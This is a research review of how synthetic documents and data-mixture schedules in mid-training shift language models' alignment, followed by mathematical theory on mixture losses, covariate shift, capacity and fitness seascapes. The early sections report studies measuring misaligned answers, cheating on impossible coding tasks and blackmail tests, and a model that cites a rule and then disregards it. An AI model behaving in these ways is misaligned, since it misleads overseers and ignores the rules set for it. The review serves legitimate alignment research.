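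| Training data | Synthetic tokens | Base, article questions | Base, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, no added documents | – | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 29.2 |
| Text about AI filtered out | – | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Aligned documents throughout | 5.5B | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Aligned, mid-training only | 0.5B | 6.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 | 21.6 |
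| Aligned, final stage only | 0.5B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 12.6 |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 5.5B | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 19.0 |
| Misaligned, mid-training only | 0.5B | 67.2 | 59.8 | 44.6 | 37.9 |
| Misaligned, final stage only | 0.5B | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 | 39.0 |

In the base models, documents had a larger effect in both directions when they were added later in training. In the final stage, the documents made up half of the text, compared with 1% in mid-training, and much less other text came after them. The learning rate does not explain the difference in effect between these two stages. Both used the same number of document tokens and a cosine schedule from the same peak to zero, so the total learning rate applied to the documents was about the same.

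Training on more documents did not help the base models either. Models trained on the documents throughout had the same half a billion tokens of them in mid-training and another 5 billion before it, but they changed less than models that had only the half billion. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

Post-training changes the order, and the model with aligned documents throughout does best, with 13.2% misaligned answers against 15.2% for the final-stage variant. This 2-point gap is weak evidence because the standard errors are 1.5 and 0.7 points, and they reflect only variation between prompts, since the team trained each model once. With a system prompt that describes the model as helpful, honest and harmless, the two variants score 9.3% and 9.4%. When the team also filtered text about AI out of the other data, the final-stage variant did better on the original prompt,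 at 11.9% against 15.6%. Adding aligned documents only in the final stage therefore comes close to including them throughout, with less than a tenth as many documents.

The effect was much less durable when the data was inserted only in mid-training. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 6.0% to 24.2% during post-training, so a low rate in the base model did not guarantee a low rate in the assistant.

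The strangest result is that training on misaligned documents throughout left the post-trained model with fewer misaligned answers than the baseline (26.9% against 34.9%), while training on them late left it with more. Tice and colleagues point to other work in which early exposure to unwanted behaviour made that behaviour easier to suppress in post-training. If that is the reason here, the same documents can help or harm depending on when the model is trained on them.

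On the same article questions, the post-trained OLMo 3 7B scored 15.2% and OLMo 2 7B scored 17.3% without any of these documents, while Llama 2 7B scored 44.1%. Tice and colleagues took most of their post-training recipe from OLMo 3 but left out reinforcement learning, and its safety data mainly covered misuse, such as requests for dangerous or toxic material. Their documents improved a weak baseline, and a different training pipeline produced about the same score without them. The documents also lowered the average score on seven capability tests by 2 to 4 points.

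### What later training undoes

Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the post-trained versions of these models on another 728 million tokens of unrelated multiple-choice questions and Python conversations, and the rates of misaligned answers stayed about the same. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports made the models give misaligned answers on other subjects too, and the aligned documents did not consistently protect against this.

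In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which later data overrides the synthetic documents used in mid-training. They mid-trained three base models (Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion parameters, and GLM-4.5-Air with 110 billion) on between 1 million and 1 billion tokens. Half of those tokens were synthetic documents and half were replay from OLMo 3's mid-training mixture. They then applied general instruction tuning, followed by fine-tuning on the task itself.

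In the main task, the model assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world. One set of documents describes dispatchers who follow a charter. Among crews that have enough skill for the voyage and have made fewer than three runs that week, the charter gives priority to the one with the fewest runs that year, regardless of price. The other set describes dispatchers who pick the cheapest crew. In the "ambiguous" fine-tuning examples, both motives lead to the same choice. The test uses cases where the motives conflict.

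Baines and colleagues also invented a programming language, "Python 4", with a double semicolon at the end of every line and a third truth value called Perhaps. The table shows what survived.

| What the documents taught | Later fine-tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter (GLM) | 8,192 ambiguous examples | Follows the charter in 90% of conflicts |
| Follow the charter (GLM) | The same, but 2% favour the cheapest crew | 13% |
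| Pick the cheapest crew (GLM) | 8,192 ambiguous examples | Picks the cheapest in 92% of conflicts |
| Pick the cheapest crew (GLM) | The same, but 2% favour the charter | 46% |
| Two charter rules missing from fine-tuning (GLM) | Examples of the other five rules | Follows them in 53% of cases, against 19% without the documents |
| The same two rules (Gemma 3 27B) | Examples of the other five rules | 37%, against 26% |
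| Four Python 4 rules missing from fine-tuning | Examples of four other rules | Use of the missing rules falls during fine-tuning |
| Facts about the charter (GLM) | Ambiguous examples, with or without the 2% | The model still knows them |

The 2% is 164 examples, compared with 190 million tokens of mid-training. In all three models, changing the mix of fine-tuning examples affected behaviour more than large changes in the number of mid-training tokens did. A smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, showed no effect from the documents in any amount.

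Facts survived best, and a general motive survived as long as nothing in the later data contradicted it. Specific rules survived only in part when fine-tuning never demonstrated them. Some of that partial success came from worked examples in the documents. When the team replaced the worked examples of the two rules missing from fine-tuning with the same amount of general description, the benefit shrank in both models. This is a problem for the more ambitious uses of the method, which are meant to cover situations developers cannot demonstrate in advance.

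The kind of post-training also mattered. Baines and colleagues trained the base version of a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on the documents, then added the resulting parameter changes to the public assistant version. After supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34%. After reinforcement learning on the same kind of task, without written reasoning, the difference from the control was only 8%. A version that did reason in writing often used ideas from the charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting the charter word for word, but then picked the cheapest crew.

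Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that later training could reduce an advantage gained from earlier training even when the two didn't conflict. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 3,000 documents favouring animals and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Both copies then had ordinary instruction tuning unrelated to animals. The copies were scored on ANIMA, a set of 26 open-ended questions about situations that affect animals, and a language model graded the answers.

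| Later instruction tuning | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The first model starts with a large lead partly because it trained on about 27 times as many tokens on the subject. The lead disappears after 5,000 further examples. This does not mean the models lost all concern for animals, because both were trained in favour of animals and the comparison includes no model without that training.

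A separate experiment suggests that a more general change in values can last. Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared models trained on documents about animals with models trained on documents about urban density. The animal documents never mentioned humans, but the models trained on them scored higher on a 15-question test of compassion towards people, and the difference was still significant after instruction tuning.

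Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the order of training explains why a few thousand examples did so much here, when billions of tokens of post-training left part of the effect in place for Tice and colleagues. They added their documents to a model that was already an assistant, so this stage was closer to fine-tuning than to mid-training as most developers practise it. Their dose was also about a hundredth of the smallest one in *Alignment Pretraining*, and they updated only a small set of added parameters.

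### Knowledge is harder to put back

Behaviour may be easy to shift because the model already knows how to behave either way, but that reason doesn't apply to facts it has never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The main phase had 500 billion tokens and the annealing phase 50 billion. Their strong filter discarded every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main data. Their weak filter passed those documents to a classifier, which kept many of them.

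The table shows accuracy on questions about the subject. In the multiple-choice version, the prompt lists all four options, while in the other version the model scores each answer separately. Random guessing would give 25%.

| Filter in main phase | Filter in annealing | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Strong | Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% |
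| Strong | Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% |
| Weak | Weak | 35.3% | 25.7% |
| Weak | Strong | 36.8% | 25.2% |

Filtering both phases brought the second score down to about chance, and varying the filter's strength in either phase changed the results by less than 3 points. None of these models had a filter in only one phase, so the experiment does not show what filtering the main phase or the annealing phase alone would achieve. The team released filtered and unfiltered checkpoints from the end of the main phase, so others could run that comparison.

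The filtered models' ignorance lasted through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject. In the dispatch task, by contrast, 164 examples were enough to change which crew the model chose. This is probably because fine-tuning had to teach the filtered models a body of facts, while the dispatch model only had to switch between two policies it could already carry out. Filtering gave limited protection, though, because the filtered models could still use such facts when a prompt supplied them.

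O'Brien and colleagues mixed false information about the filtered subject into the annealing phase, hoping the filtered models would know even less about it. This brought no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on the subject, perhaps because even false documents made them more familiar with it. For behaviour, however, adding text worked better than removing it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, filtering out text about AI lowered the base model's rate of misaligned answers from 44.7% to 30.9%, while adding aligned documents to unfiltered text lowered it to 9.2%.

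O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which don't require such knowledge. A model may need examples of bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. The aligned documents are consistent with this, because they often describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and then rejects it.

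### Do the tests measure values?

For each article question, Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation makes the aligned choice. A model could learn from these documents what an AI is supposed to answer and still act differently when given a real task. If so, the tests would measure what the model has learned to say about AI rather than how it tends to behave.

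Tice and colleagues accept that the benefit may come mainly from the similarity between their training documents and their test questions. The textbook questions are partial evidence against this, because they had no matching documents and the results still moved almost as much as on the article questions. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about the same kinds of risk. The benefit was also far smaller when the team trained on less similar material, such as public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion.

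Tice and colleagues also checked the test on models whose alignment they already had some evidence about. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, gave under 1% misaligned answers when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. Models fine-tuned on harmful advice also scored much worse than before. These checks show that the labels are clear and that the test responds to real misalignment, but they don't rule out that it also responds to statements a model has learned. Changing one line of instruction reversed nearly all of GPT-5.2's answers, so the answers depend heavily on which character the model takes itself to be describing. Tice and colleagues write that their scores reflect propensities and not the ability to carry out misaligned actions, which their models were too weak to attempt.

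OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a more demanding test. OpenAI started with a model about the size of its o4-mini reasoning model. It trained one copy on the aligned documents from *Alignment Pretraining* and another on the misaligned ones, using 340 million tokens for each. A third copy got neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, without safety training.

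On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models came out in the expected order, with smaller gaps than before. On chat tests, which included deception, blackmail and compliance with the company's rules for its models, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents did not differ consistently, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, such as impossible coding problems that tempt it to cheat, the three models' averages did not differ significantly.

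This is the best evidence for the objection, since the effect was clear in cases similar to the documents and faded in less similar ones. It also suggests that some of the benefit comes from making alignment more prominent, whatever the AI in the document does. But OpenAI tested only one kind of document at one point in training, and 340 million tokens may not have been enough.

In the dispatch experiments, fine-tuning with 2% contrary examples reduced the model's charter-following choices from 90% to 13%. The model still discussed and endorsed the charter, and claimed to prefer rules over profit, about as often as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change.

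The same experiments also count against the broadest form of the objection. When the fine-tuning was ambiguous, the documents determined what the model did in a task, and it kept choosing the charter's crew at a steady rate even as Baines and colleagues raised that crew's price. After the contrary examples, the rate fell sharply as the price rose. The steady rate in the ambiguous case shows that the model had learned more than a sentence to repeat, even if a few examples can remove the preference.

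When the value is concern for animals, a model's statements are harder to separate from its behaviour, because a model that gives advice acts by writing. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used open questions about unfamiliar situations, including some with fictional species, and their result held when they made the wording more neutral. Both models also passed control questions about things that cannot plausibly feel, so they had not just learned to express concern for everything. However, nobody has yet checked the automatic grader against human experts.

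Some evidence from agent tasks is more favourable. Baines and colleagues cite work by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, which found that training on documents about the company's constitution for its models improved behaviour on agent tests that the training had not covered. The improvement could last through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI found no effect on agent tasks, but the two companies used different documents, models and post-training, and it is not clear which of these explains the different results.

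## Is a changing data mixture a changing objective?

Changing the data mixture changes the loss that training minimizes at that point, but not necessarily what the developer wants from the finished model. It may also change the model that unlimited training would produce, depending on whether the sources disagree about how the same text continues and whether the model has enough capacity to learn all of them.

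### Four meanings of "objective"

| Meaning | Example | Does mid-training change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the loss | Minus the log of the probability given to the next token | Usually not |
| Mixture loss at a given moment | An average with 0.6% mathematics early in OLMo 2's training and 20.8% late | Yes |
| Developer's goal for the finished model | High scores on certain tests after post-training | Not necessarily |
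| What the trained model itself pursues, if anything | Choosing crews by a charter even when it costs more | The other three do not settle it |

Researchers use "objective" in more than one sense. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* calls the mixture loss at time t "the training objective", but chooses the schedule to minimise the final loss on mathematics. Liu and colleagues describe training as a sequence of phases, each with its own dataset and its own loss. In mid-training, usually only the dataset changes.

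The mixture loss and the developer's goal can differ even when the mixture stays the same throughout. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, keep two sets of weights apart. The training weights w_k are the shares of the sources in the data. The target weights, here written v_k, express how much the developer cares about each source. If θ(w) is the model that results from training on mixture w, the developer wants

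$$w^* = \arg\min_{w}\sum_k v_k\,L_k(\theta(w))$$

The best training weights generally differ from the target weights. In Dai and Zheng's theory, this is partly because some sources are harder to learn and need more examples. A developer who cares equally about web text and code may therefore get the best result from an uneven mixture.

### When the weights change the ideal prediction

Consider first a model with unlimited capacity and unlimited training. Source k produces the context x with probability p_k(x) and follows it with the token y with probability p_k(y|x). If the model's prediction is q(y|x), its mixture loss is

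$$L_w(q) = -\sum_x\sum_y\Bigl[\sum_k w_k\,p_k(x)\,p_k(y\mid x)\Bigr]\log q(y\mid x)$$

An unlimited model can choose its prediction for each context separately. For any one context, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are proportional to the bracket, for the same reason that the best probability of an AI resisting shutdown equals its frequency in the data. Dividing by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives the ideal predictor:

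$$p^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,p_k(x)\,p_k(y\mid x)}{\sum_k w_k\,p_k(x)}$$

This is an average of the sources' own predictions, each weighted by the probability that the context came from that source. The weights w_k don't affect the average if only one source could have produced the context, or if all the sources continue it in the same way.

In other cases, the weights matter. Suppose the data contain only web text and mathematics, and a certain context is ten times as common in mathematics as on the web. A digit follows it 80% of the time in mathematics and 10% of the time on the web. With 2% mathematics in the mixture, the probability that the context comes from mathematics is

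$$\frac{0.02\times 10}{0.02\times 10+0.98\times 1}\approx 0.17$$

The ideal probability of a digit is then 0.17 × 0.8 + 0.83 × 0.1, or about 0.22. If mathematics makes up 20% of the mixture, the context comes from mathematics with probability 0.71, and the ideal probability of a digit rises to 0.60. If a model kept predicting 0.22, its average loss in this context would be about 0.34 higher than the new ideal.

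The effect depends on how clearly the context points to one source:

| How much more common the context is in mathematics | Ideal probability of a digit, 2% mathematics | Ideal probability of a digit, 20% mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Equally common | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| 10 times | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 times | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Further tokens usually give more evidence about which source a document came from, so the mixture weights should matter most at the start of a document or after a short prompt. Halfway through a long proof, the ideal prediction hardly depends on these weights. A short test question about an AI facing a choice could come from many kinds of text, which may be one reason why documents about AI shifted base models' answers when added late in training.

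### Covariate shift

Statisticians have studied the case in which the sources agree. They call it covariate shift: the inputs x become more or less common, but the relation between x and y stays the same. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short derivation of what follows. Let θ* be parameters that reproduce the true relation exactly. For any source k and any other parameters θ,

$$L_k(\theta)-L_k(\theta^*) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_k}\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)\Bigr] \ge 0$$

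KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from predicting with one distribution when another is true. It is never negative, so θ* has the lowest possible loss on every source, and therefore on every mixture of them, whatever the weights.

This argument requires a model that can represent the true relation. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) showed that if the model can represent the relation, ordinary unweighted training is the best choice once there is enough data. If it cannot, the best weight for each example is the ratio of how common its input is in the target population to how common it is in the training data. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves a stronger result for models that can represent the relation: no method beats ordinary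 maximum likelihood fitted to the training data by more than a constant factor.

When a model is too simple to fit all the data, its best fit depends on how the data are weighted. A straight line, for example, can't follow a whole curve, so it fits best where most of the data lie, and moving the data moves the line. A curve of the right shape would fit everywhere, regardless of the weighting.

Language models depart from the ideal case in two ways. First, a document's source is not always clear from its text, so the same context can have different continuations, as in the digit example. A label at the start of every document would remove that problem. With "mathematics" in the context, the ideal probability of a digit would be 0.8 regardless of each source's share of the mixture. Second, a real model has limited capacity, and a label would not help with that.

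### Limited capacity

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, treat a well-trained model as one that packs a bag of fixed size with the most valuable information. Suppose it can store M bits and uses M₁ of them for facts from a small dataset, leaving the rest for web text. The dataset makes up a share r of the mixture, each fact has a frequency p within the dataset, and all the facts together contain H bits. If F(m) is the lowest loss on web text that m bits allow, the mixture loss is

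$$r\bigl[C+p\,(H-M_1)\bigr]+(1-r)\,F(M-M_1), \qquad 0\le M_1\le H$$

where C is a constant. Storing one more bit of facts lowers the first part by rp. It raises the second part by (1−r) times the slope of F, because the model has one bit less for web text. Extra capacity brings smaller and smaller gains on web text, so the first bit taken away is the cheapest. If even that bit costs more than it gains, the best model stores no facts at all:

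$$r\,p \le (1-r)\,\lvert F'(M)\rvert \;\Rightarrow\; M_1 = 0$$

Gu and colleagues tested this by mixing web text with invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. A 70-million-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens learned almost nothing from 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% of the data or less. Its accuracy began to climb steadily only once the share passed 30%. With a larger set of biographies, the accuracy of a 410-million-parameter model stayed near zero up to 30% and reached 80% when the share was 40%.

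Longer training barely helped. With biographies making up 20% of the mixture, the smaller model could still recall almost none of them after 512 billion tokens, when it had trained on each one about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues got better results by removing half of the larger set of biographies, so that each remaining one appeared twice as often. This raised the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy from near zero to 37%.

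The mixture weights matter here even though the context reveals which dataset it came from. Only the biographies contain the words "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", so a model with unlimited capacity would learn the answer however small their share of the data, but a model with limited capacity learns it only if the fact is common enough to justify the capacity it uses. Raising the share of a small dataset in mid-training could therefore change which facts the best model of a given size would contain.

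Larger models have lower thresholds. Gu and colleagues measured how frequent a fact must be for models of different sizes to learn it, and their fit implies that a model ten times as large can learn facts roughly 14 times as rare. The larger model still fails to learn facts that fall below its own threshold. Gu and colleagues also expect the jumps to be less sudden in real text, because a source such as Wikipedia mixes simple and complicated knowledge that becomes worth learning at different points.

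Dai and Zheng describe this more gradual case with a theory in which sources share common skills, such as basic grammar, but differ in their rare ones. The model learns each source's skills from most to least frequent, up to a cutoff. Giving a source more weight extends its cutoff to rarer skills, which leaves less capacity for the rare skills of other sources. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) also treats the division of capacity as depending on the mixture and the size of the model.

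### Does the effect of the weights wear off?

Some experiments with image classifiers suggest that loss weights lose their effect if training continues for long enough. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs and multiplied the loss on one class by factors as small as 1/256. Early in training, the loss weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but this effect had disappeared after 1,000 passes over the data.

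Models trained with different weightings also agreed on 82% of the test images, while models that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. The comparison is a little uneven because the 82% figure uses a majority vote over nine models for each weighting, which evens out random differences. Still, it shows no sign of a lasting effect from the weighting.

The effect of the importance weights fades because these networks could classify every training image correctly. A model that can fit all the examples doesn't have to do worse on some to do better on others, so there is no trade-off for the weights to influence. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) developed a theory of this fading effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

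Language pretraining is different because the same short context often has several continuations, so no model can predict them all with certainty, and because developers train on most of the text only once or a few times. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned a language model to recognise paraphrases, the predictions under the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle, whereas such fine-tuning typically runs for three or four. A penalty on large parameters, similar to the weight decay in language model training, also restored part of the weights' effect.

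In their most relevant result for data mixtures, removing images of one class had a lasting effect on the predictions, unlike lowering its weight. Lowering the weight of the other class by the same factor did not correct this. Removing images is closer to what developers of language models do, because they change a mixture by sampling. The fading effect of weighting is therefore a poor reason to expect a late change of mixture to make no difference.

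### Splitting a change in the loss

The earlier split of a change in mixture loss into reweighting and learning covered a single switch of mixtures. For a mixture that changes continuously, with small steps and no gradient noise, it becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}L_{w(t)}(\theta_t) = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{dw_k}{dt}\,L_k(\theta_t)}_{\text{changed weights}} \;-\; \underbrace{\eta_t\,\bigl\lVert\nabla L_{w(t)}(\theta_t)\bigr\rVert^2}_{\text{learning}}$$

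The learning part can only lower the current mixture loss. If the weights are constant, the loss changes only through learning, so the whole run minimizes one fixed function. Training still lowers the current mixture loss at every moment when the weights change, but that loss becomes a different function as they do.

It can also move uphill on an individual source. The loss on source j changes at the rate

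$$\frac{dL_j}{dt} = -\eta_t\,\nabla L_j(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L_{w(t)}(\theta_t)$$

This is positive, meaning that the model gets worse on source j, whenever the source's gradient points against the gradient of the mixture.

Changing the mixture weights can also change the loss without affecting what the model learns on average. In the regression model of Zhu and colleagues, where good and bad data differ only in label noise, noise with variance σ² adds σ²/2 to the loss. Switching from data with a variance of 4 to data with a variance of 1 immediately lowers the loss by 1.5 but leaves the average gradient unchanged.

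### Is a schedule just a fixed average mixture?

One could argue that only the average mixture matters, not the order, because a model that trains on web text and then on mathematics trains on the same amount of each as it would if the two were mixed throughout.

This is nearly true for single steps. Let A and B be two batches with gradients g_A and g_B, and let H_A and H_B be their Hessians, the matrices that describe how each gradient changes as the parameters move. After a step on A, the gradient of B has changed by about −ηH_B g_A. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) compares the two orders, and the difference is

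$$\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2\,(H_B\,g_A - H_A\,g_B)$$

At a learning rate of 0.01, η² is only 0.0001. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) checked the formula numerically and found that the measured difference was 99–100% of the predicted one at learning rates up to 0.01. The paper cautions that the result is exact only for one small step.

Over whole phases, the difference adds up. Reversing two phases of n steps each takes n² swaps of neighbouring steps, so the total effect grows roughly with (ηn)² at first. Suppose web text pulls a parameter towards 0 and mathematics pulls it towards 1, with equal strength. The parameter starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.01. Swapping one step of each changes the result by 0.0001. With 230 steps of each, enough to close 90% of the gap to either target, the results are:

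| Order | Final value |
|---|---|
| Web text, then mathematics | 0.90 |
| Mathematics, then web text | 0.09 |
| Even mixture throughout | 0.495 |

All three runs have the same average mixture. *Commute Your Domains* (2025) derives the general rule for losses of this kind. The results of the two orders differ by the distance between the targets times the fraction of the remaining distance to its target that each phase closes, here 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

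In the run that ends with mathematics, the average loss does not fall steadily, because the parameter passes 0.5, where that loss is lowest, and continues to 0.90. If the developer kept alternating the two phases, the parameter would keep moving back and forth between about 0.09 and 0.91. No fixed function of the parameter could fall throughout such a cycle, because the parameter returns to its starting point.

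The fixed-average view works best when the learning rate is constant and the sources don't push the parameters in different directions. Even then, the accumulated noise depends on when each source is used, according to the quadratic theory in *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*. When the learning rate changes, the share of tokens is no longer the relevant average, as the experiments with a fixed amount of mathematics data showed.

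### Is a schedule a route to one goal?

A better argument is that the goal stays fixed while the mixture changes. Bengio and colleagues' 2009 definition of a curriculum requires the sequence of training distributions to end with the target distribution. *Curriculum Learning with a Progression Function* (2020) describes a similar arrangement in reinforcement learning, where an agent practises on intermediate tasks before the final task, which is the one the designer wants it to learn. On this view, the early mixtures are preparation for the final one.

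The theory of data schedules shows that a constant goal can require a changing mixture. It fixes the goal, the lowest expected loss on mathematics at the end, and searches over all schedules with the same budget of mathematical data. For each step t, one can calculate how much the final loss would fall if that step contained slightly more mathematics. For the features specific to mathematics, this marginal value is

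$$M(t) = \eta_t\sum_i\lambda_i^2\bigl(e_i^2 + n_i(t)\bigr)$$

Here λ_i is the curvature for feature i, e_i² is the part of its squared initial error that remains at the end of training, and n_i(t) is the part of the final variance that comes from noise up to step t. The best schedule uses only mathematics when M(t) is above a threshold and only web text when it is below. It mixes the two only when M(t) equals the threshold.

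At a constant learning rate, M(t) rises throughout the run, so the best schedule switches once, from pure web text to pure mathematics. The switch completely changes the mixture loss but not the developer's goal.

Some methods adjust the weights automatically, and they can also have a constant goal. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models*, list "online min-max optimization" as one family. A simple version is

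$$\min_\theta\max_w\sum_k w_k L_k(\theta) = \min_\theta\max_k L_k(\theta)$$

The weights move towards whichever source currently has the highest loss, so they may change constantly, but the goal is always to make the highest loss as low as possible.

But mid-training does not fully fit the curriculum view, because the last mixture is rarely the target distribution. Mathematics made up a fifth of OLMo 2's late mixture because the model was weak at it, not because its developers expected a fifth of all future text to be mathematics. The tests they used to choose the data show their goal more clearly than the mixture does. A developer can also change the goal during a run, and readers could not tell this from the schedule alone.

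The word "curriculum" also leaves open whether the objective changes. *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (2020) gives a broader definition, in which a curriculum is any sequence of training criteria, so the tasks, the model's capacity and even the loss function may change during training. Under that definition, a curriculum can be a changing objective in almost every sense.

### Do all sources share an optimum?

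If one set of parameters were best for every source, changing the mixture would change only the path and speed of training. By the derivation for covariate shift, this requires that each context have the same distribution of continuations in every source, and that the model be able to represent that distribution.

Both of the 2026 theories of data schedules assume a shared optimum. Zhu and colleagues give all the data the same true parameters and vary only the random error in the labels. In *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*, the losses on web text and mathematics are lowest at the same point and differ only in curvature. These assumptions make the equations solvable but exclude the case in which late data pull the model towards a different optimum. The theories can therefore explain why timing affects noise and the speed of learning, but they can't show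 whether a new mixture also changes the optimum.

The order of training on two datasets can matter even when their losses share an optimum. If the curvature of the two losses varies differently across the parameters, the two orders can give different results after a limited number of steps. Without noise, this difference disappears as the model approaches the optimum, because both gradients shrink to zero. If the optima differ, as in the example with targets 0 and 1, longer phases do not remove the difference.

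The digit example shows that a model reading unlabelled text cannot be exactly optimal for every data source at once, since web pages and mathematics continue the same context differently. The experiments with biographies show that limited capacity creates further conflicts. How much this matters in practice is less clear, because the source is usually obvious from a long context and large models have the capacity to learn a great deal about both web text and mathematics.

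Some evidence suggests that the conflict between sources is often mild. In Liu and colleagues' mid-training experiments, larger gains on the fine-tuning task tended to go with better retention of web text (correlation 0.64). If the sources constantly conflicted, one would expect larger gains to go with worse retention.

A trade-off between the two losses would not prove a conflict either. In the mathematics experiments, schedules that lowered the loss on mathematics often raised it on web text. Under the quadratic theory, this can happen even when the two losses share an optimum, because noise accumulates in features specific to web text while the model trains only on mathematics. Measuring the loss on web text by position in the document could help distinguish the explanations. If the loss rises because the two sources continue the same context differently, the increase should be largest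 near the start, where the context leaves the source uncertain.

### What the trained model pursues

A model could be said to pursue an outcome if it reliably chooses actions that lead to it across many situations. Neither the loss nor the developer's goal determines whether a model pursues an outcome, or which one.

One reason is that the ideal predictor is undefined for a context that no source contains, because every p_k(x) is zero and the formula gives 0/0. The mixture loss does not constrain predictions there, so the model's prediction depends on how it generalises from other contexts. A new kind of task for an AI agent may present such a context.

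In the dispatch experiments, for example, two models had the same ambiguous fine-tuning, and the two possible motives could not be distinguished from the final loss. When those motives conflicted, each model usually followed the one in the documents it had trained on earlier.

The reverse also happens: OpenAI's two models trained on opposite documents about AI did not differ significantly on agent tasks after the same post-training.

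## How similar is this to natural selection in a changing environment?

Training on a changing data mixture is mathematically close to natural selection in a changing environment, but the mechanisms are quite different. In both, performance changes partly through adaptation and partly because conditions shift. Both also track slow shifts and average over fast ones. In training, however, developers plan the shifts, deliberately lower the learning rate and update a single model. Natural selection acts on a varied population that often alters its own environment.

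Fitness in biology means reproductive success. A fitness landscape assigns a fitness to every genotype, or genetic makeup, and people usually picture it as a surface with hills and valleys. When the environment changes, the surface changes too. Parks, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes*, write the fitness of genotype g as

$$F(g) = f(g, e(t))$$

where e(t) is the state of the environment at time t. This changing surface is a fitness seascape. They credit the idea to David Merrell in 1994, and its formal theory to Ville Mustonen and Michael Lässig, who published it in 2009.

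Peppered moths are the textbook case of natural selection in a changing environment. *Inferring fitness seascapes from evolutionary histories* (Gao, Lee and Barton, 2025) recounts how dark moths spread during the Industrial Revolution because they were harder to see in smoky surroundings, and how pale moths returned when the pollution declined. Selection favoured moths that left more offspring in both periods, but the colour that helped them do so changed. Similarly, a language model learns to predict the next token in both a phase of web text and a phase of mathematics, but the skills that help may differ. Predicting which moths or skills will do well next therefore also requires knowledge of the environment or the data mixture.

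### A moving optimum

The simplest seascape has one peak, which moves. Held, Nourmohammad and Lässig (2014), in *Adaptive evolution of molecular phenotypes*, study a trait such as the activity of a gene. If z is an individual's trait value and z*(t) the best value at time t, fitness is

$$f(z,t) = f^* - c\,\bigl(z-z^*(t)\bigr)^2$$

With a fixed optimum this is stabilising selection, in which individuals far from the optimum on either side leave fewer offspring. When the optimum moves, the population's average z̄ moves after it. Leaving out mutation and chance, it does so at a rate equal to the variance V of the trait times the slope of fitness:

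$$\frac{d\bar z}{dt} = V\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \bar z} = 2cV\,(z^*-\bar z)$$

This is the earlier one-parameter training example with 2cV in place of the learning rate. If the optimum moves at a steady speed u, the average eventually trails it by u/(2cV). With 2cV = 0.01 and an optimum that moves by 0.001 per generation, the lag is 0.1. Doubling the variance would halve the lag.

Variation also has a cost. The mean fitness of the population is

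$$\bar f = f^* - c\,(\bar z - z^*)^2 - cV$$

The second term is the loss caused by the lag. The third arises because individuals are scattered around the average, so most of them miss the optimum even when the average is at the optimum. Like a high learning rate, variation speeds up adaptation and adds noise. Developers reduce the noise from a high learning rate by annealing, but nothing in the model of Held and colleagues corresponds to this, because the variance stays nearly constant while the average follows the optimum.

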